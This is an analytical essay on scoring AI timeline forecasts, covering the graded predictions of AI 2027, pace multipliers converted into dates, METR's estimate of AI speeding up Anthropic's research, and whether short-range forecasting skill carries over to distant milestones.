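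A near-term result favours one timeline over another only if the two implied different probabilities for it. If one forecaster gave an event a 60% chance and another gave it 50%, its occurrence would favour the first forecaster's timeline by a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If they had given it 90% and 10%, the ratio would be 9. Choosing between timelines with a calibration dataset therefore requires knowing what each timeline implied about the events in it, which is often very little. A person can forecast benchmark scores well by extending a trend line and get a date for AGI from an unrelated argument.

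### Different timelines, equal scores

The AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 also asked people when they expected high-level machine intelligence, so Epoch AI could compare how well respondents with short and long timelines forecast the five benchmarks related to AI research. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and higher scores are better.

| Expected high-level machine intelligence | Mean score | Median score |
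|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The people with longer timelines did slightly better. But if the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

People with short timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores than people with long timelines. This helped their accuracy on benchmarks such as Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt it on those such as SWE-bench Verified, where the median was too high. The groups' forecasts overlapped more than their timelines might suggest. Someone can expect fast benchmark progress and still have a long timeline if they doubt that benchmarks measure anything close to usefulness.

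Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy machine-learning problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Somebody who thinks this gap is wide could have forecast the RE-Bench result perfectly and still not expect automated research until 2050.

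The survey was a weak test of timelines as long as Erdil's. About 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of the "after 2030" group expected it in the 2030s.

Revenue might distinguish the two views better than benchmarks do, because people who doubt that AI is useful should expect customers to pay less for it. Revenue grew much faster than the median respondent had forecast, which counts somewhat against the doubters. But Epoch AI compared the two groups only on benchmarks, so we don't know which group forecast revenue more accurately.

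### Grading *AI 2027*

Few forecasts connect near-term predictions to distant ones explicitly enough for anyone to test the connection. The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025. It includes numerical predictions for 2025 and 2026. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

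Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in February 2026. Their method is to write a detailed trajectory, later check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The check matters because changing the speed can't fix a scenario that predicts the wrong events.

They express speed as a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, so the multiplier is roughly 2/6, or 0.33.

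For a benchmark, one could instead compare the actual gain with the predicted one. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of 0.19. These are illustrations, not the published grades, but even one prediction needs a rule for converting a miss into a rate of progress.

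| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn by the end of 2025 | About $20bn |
| Leading company's valuation | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
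| Speedup of AI software research from using AI | A rising speedup | Well behind pace |

The coding time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario.

The grade for research speedup has a different problem, which is that Kokotajlo and colleagues overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. They hadn't yet seen METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Their later estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. Measured from that original estimate, there was almost no progress during 2025, although they think there was a good deal.

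One of the scenario's writers explained on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the very low figure of 17% came mainly from this change in the estimated level, not from slow growth. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, told a reader that the forecast was arguably graded too harshly. If five categories had equal weight, raising one from 17% to 65% would add about ten percentage points to the average.

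Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Their headline figure is about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve.

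That is a good reason to average by category. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace on average, the other eight would have to average only 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. The drawback is that averaging by category gives more weight to the research speedup, the measure whose starting point they had got wrong.

The scenario's descriptions of events did better than its numerical predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of them to be on pace. Many of these descriptions would have come true under a long timeline too, such as the one in which companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to get people to use them widely. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the passage on companies' written rules for their models was already true when they published it.

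### Turning a pace into a date

Dividing the time between publication and a predicted event by the pace multiplier gives the adjusted time from publication to the event. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that becomes 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the date to December 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months after publication, which becomes 33/0.65, or about 51 months, and moves the date to July 2029.

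| Pace | How to get this figure | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario as written | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 58% | Lowest category average | April 2028 | January 2030 |

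The choice between two defensible averages, 65% and 84%, moves superintelligence by a year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used their AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI development, to adjust the 65% dates for the slowdown they expected in the growth of computing power and the number of human researchers. The resulting dates were mid-2028 for full coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence. About half a year of the first delay and a year of the second come from the model, not the graded predictions. The model also leaves out AI's effect on hardware research. Including it would shorten the time between the two milestones.

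Even these dates were earlier than the writers' own medians for full coding automation, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland, so neither treated the conversion as a complete forecast.

The 65% figure measures progress against the scenario's pace, not against its forecasters' median expectations. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, while the scenario had one in March 2027. By the same conversion, a superhuman coder in mid-2030 would mean 23/63, or about 37%, of the scenario's pace, so progress at 65% was faster than his median implied.

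In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75%. The next month, the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the grading rules also changed. The new grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. It also graded companies' internal research speedup separately from the speedup available to the public. Readers can't tell how much AI progress had sped up unless both dates are graded under the same rules.

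A pace of 75% implied an "Automated Coder" by mid-2027, and 60% implied one by early 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. He had already noticed similar dates from three other methods, which extended trends in coding speedup, revenue and time horizons. Their agreement made him somewhat more confident.

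That agreement calls for caution because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

### Does one multiplier fit every step?

Dividing every remaining interval by the same number assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow it equally in 2027. The scenario in *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt this, because people do most of the research at first and AI systems gradually take over. An error about how quickly companies improve benchmark scores in the first stage might not recur in the second.

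In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI 2027* had predicted a speedup of that size for five months later.

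November 2026 was 19 months after the scenario's publication. Being five months ahead puts reality at month 24 of the scenario, so the multiplier is 24/19, or 1.26. Three months earlier, the broader grading had given 0.7 to 0.9. The two figures lead to very different dates for the scenario's final events:

- At 0.75, superintelligence arrives in December 2028.
- At 1.26, it arrives in June 2027.

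Both multipliers compare reality with the same scenario, and both could be right about what they measure, but neither gives a date for an event, which is what people want. Lifland and colleagues now give more weight to AI's effect on research because they think it will drive later progress.

The report also tested their model, which did badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

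Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because the acceleration since then had been less abrupt than in most of the matching futures. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

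This filtering applies the principle about likelihoods directly by keeping only the futures in which the observed result occurs. But it works only as well as the model that generated the futures. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and it then happens, the few remaining futures may include it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion.

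All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Before, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's overview of reactions to the report, quotes Lifland as saying his median had been about 2030. In earlier revisions, their timelines grew longer during 2025, and then Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

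The METR report changed their forecasts far more than the grading of *AI 2027* did. The grading had moved Kokotajlo's date by a month. The larger change makes sense if the report is accurate, because people with short and long timelines disagree strongly about how soon AI will speed up AI research, and much less about next year's benchmark scores.

The report's accuracy is harder to judge. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. The estimate of progress also came from scores on well-specified tests, so the disagreement about what such tests measure applies to it too.

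METR's range is also too wide to show whether some near-term forecasts were accurate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the truth is at the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt was right and had little reason to change his timeline, but if it's near the middle, his forecast was too low. Zvi thinks the companies' statements should have changed people's forecasts months earlier, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in acceleration can shift a date a lot, which is another reason to distrust a constant multiplier.

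Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or the companies deliberately slow it down, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody could mark the forecast wrong. The condition is useful for people deciding whether to slow AI down, but it means that the most important prediction in a calibration dataset may never resolve.

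### Do distant milestones differ in kind?

Todd offers a simpler correction than the pace multiplier. Over 18 months, leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. People who read a prediction of "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. That range corresponds to a pace multiplier between one third and 1.

The same rule would turn a date two years away into a range of two to six years. Todd's scoring doesn't test anything that far off, and the range is wide enough to include both an emergency and a fairly ordinary decade. Still, a rough correction based on a real record may be better than accepting a company's date or ignoring it.

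The opposing view is that no correction will work, because near milestones mostly consist of tasks that a program can grade and distant ones do not. Naam defends this view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with data from inside AI companies. In real work at OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because they have to be graded automatically, and that the gap between such tasks and messy real work is widening.

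Naam and METR could both be right. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone. Naam also measures the length of tasks that AI completes, while METR estimated the speed of progress. A company could advance much faster by giving thousands of short tasks to AI, even if the longest task it can hand over grows slowly.

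A writer who updated towards faster progress also provides evidence that the type of task matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies. The horizons for these two kinds of programming work therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. The writer had expected the horizon on easy-to-check tasks to be only about four times as long as on METR's.

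A forecaster could therefore have predicted METR's chart perfectly and still been wrong by a factor of five about a neighbouring type of task. Automating AI research requires abilities much further from METR's tasks than that neighbouring type does. So a good record on one measure leaves a lot of uncertainty about the next. This doesn't show that distant milestones will come late, since AI did better than expected on some work.

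### Skill over longer periods

When Levermore scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers, he warned that accuracy on its nearer questions didn't obviously predict accuracy on the more distant ones. His scoring covered less than six years, while the respondents' forecasts of human-level AI extended decades ahead.

Political forecasting has a record long enough to test whether short-range skill lasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined this record in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that nuclear weapons would spread and that national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were more accurate than the generalists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders, where expertise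 had given no advantage at short range.

This is mildly encouraging for calibration datasets. If experts beat other people on near questions in their subject, their knowledge may also help with more distant ones. But the study compared only two subjects, and its designers chose slow-moving ones to give forecasters a fair chance. National borders in 1988 were a good guide to borders ten years later, even after the collapse of the Soviet Union, whereas AI ability in 2016 was a poor guide to AI ability in 2026.

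Skill may also fail to carry over when a forecast is right only about its easier parts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a timeline model that was fairly close on how much companies would spend on computing power and how much it would cost. According to a later review by Scott Alexander, the model badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, at about 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. That error made the model's dates too late, and someone who scored only the spending and cost forecasts would have trusted those dates too much.

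*AI 2027* showed a similar pattern in its first year. Its predictions about computing power were mostly on pace, and its larger errors were elsewhere. Lifland and Kokotajlo were probably right to give the seven predictions about computing power less weight than a simple average would have.

### What two rejected papers imply

We can use the two rejections in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues as evidence about timelines only if we know what short and long timelines implied for such agents in mid-2026. Hardly anyone had stated this beforehand. Twelve coauthors forecast the verdict, but the published totals don't show whether those who expected a rejection also had the longest timelines.

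*AI 2027* is again the most specific source. In the scenario, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026 and fully automates coding soon after. Lifland and Kokotajlo stress that they had not predicted that AI would be great at all parts of research by the end of 2025. An agent that does all the engineering but shows poor scientific judgement is about what a reader of the scenario should have expected in the summer of 2026, and somebody who expects automated research in 2045 should have expected it too.

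Suppose a short timeline implied a 30% chance of acceptance for each paper and a long one implied 5%. A rejection would favour the long timeline by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while an acceptance would favour the short one by a factor of 6. An agent's failure is weak evidence when both sides expect it, so tasks on which they expect different results would be more useful to an organiser who wants to learn about timelines.

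Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction precise enough to test and describes what would have to happen beforehand for the prediction to be likely. Its author gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had included intermediate ones. Without these, an observer can learn very little about a forecast before its deadline.

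The verdicts will always be valid outcomes for forecasts about Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, but they were out of date within months as evidence of what AI can do now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Newer models also failed the stricter test in *Into the Unknown*, however, so the weakness hasn't simply disappeared.

The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. These results seem to contradict the shadow evaluations, where poor judgement was the main problem. But P-Zero used a newer model and tasks with checkable answers, and either difference could explain the better result. Kirgis and colleagues' planned test of Claude Opus 5 should help separate the two explanations.

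Kapoor and Narayanan leave open the possibility that timelines do not depend much on open-ended research. METR's estimate makes this more plausible because, if the estimate is right, AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably within months of the two rejections.

However, a speedup of 1.7 times doesn't show that the remaining work is unimportant. By Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning about bottlenecks, the speedup can't exceed 1 divided by the share of the work that AI can't speed up. A speedup of 1.7 is possible even if that share is 59%, but a speedup of 3 would require it to be no more than a third, and a speedup of 10 no more than a tenth.

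People who think that half of AI research will resist automation should give almost no chance to a threefold speedup in research from AI alone. People who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should think that speedup quite likely before the end of that year. A reliable measurement of the speedup would strongly favour one side, if it were based on research progress and not just on test scores whose meaning the two sides dispute.
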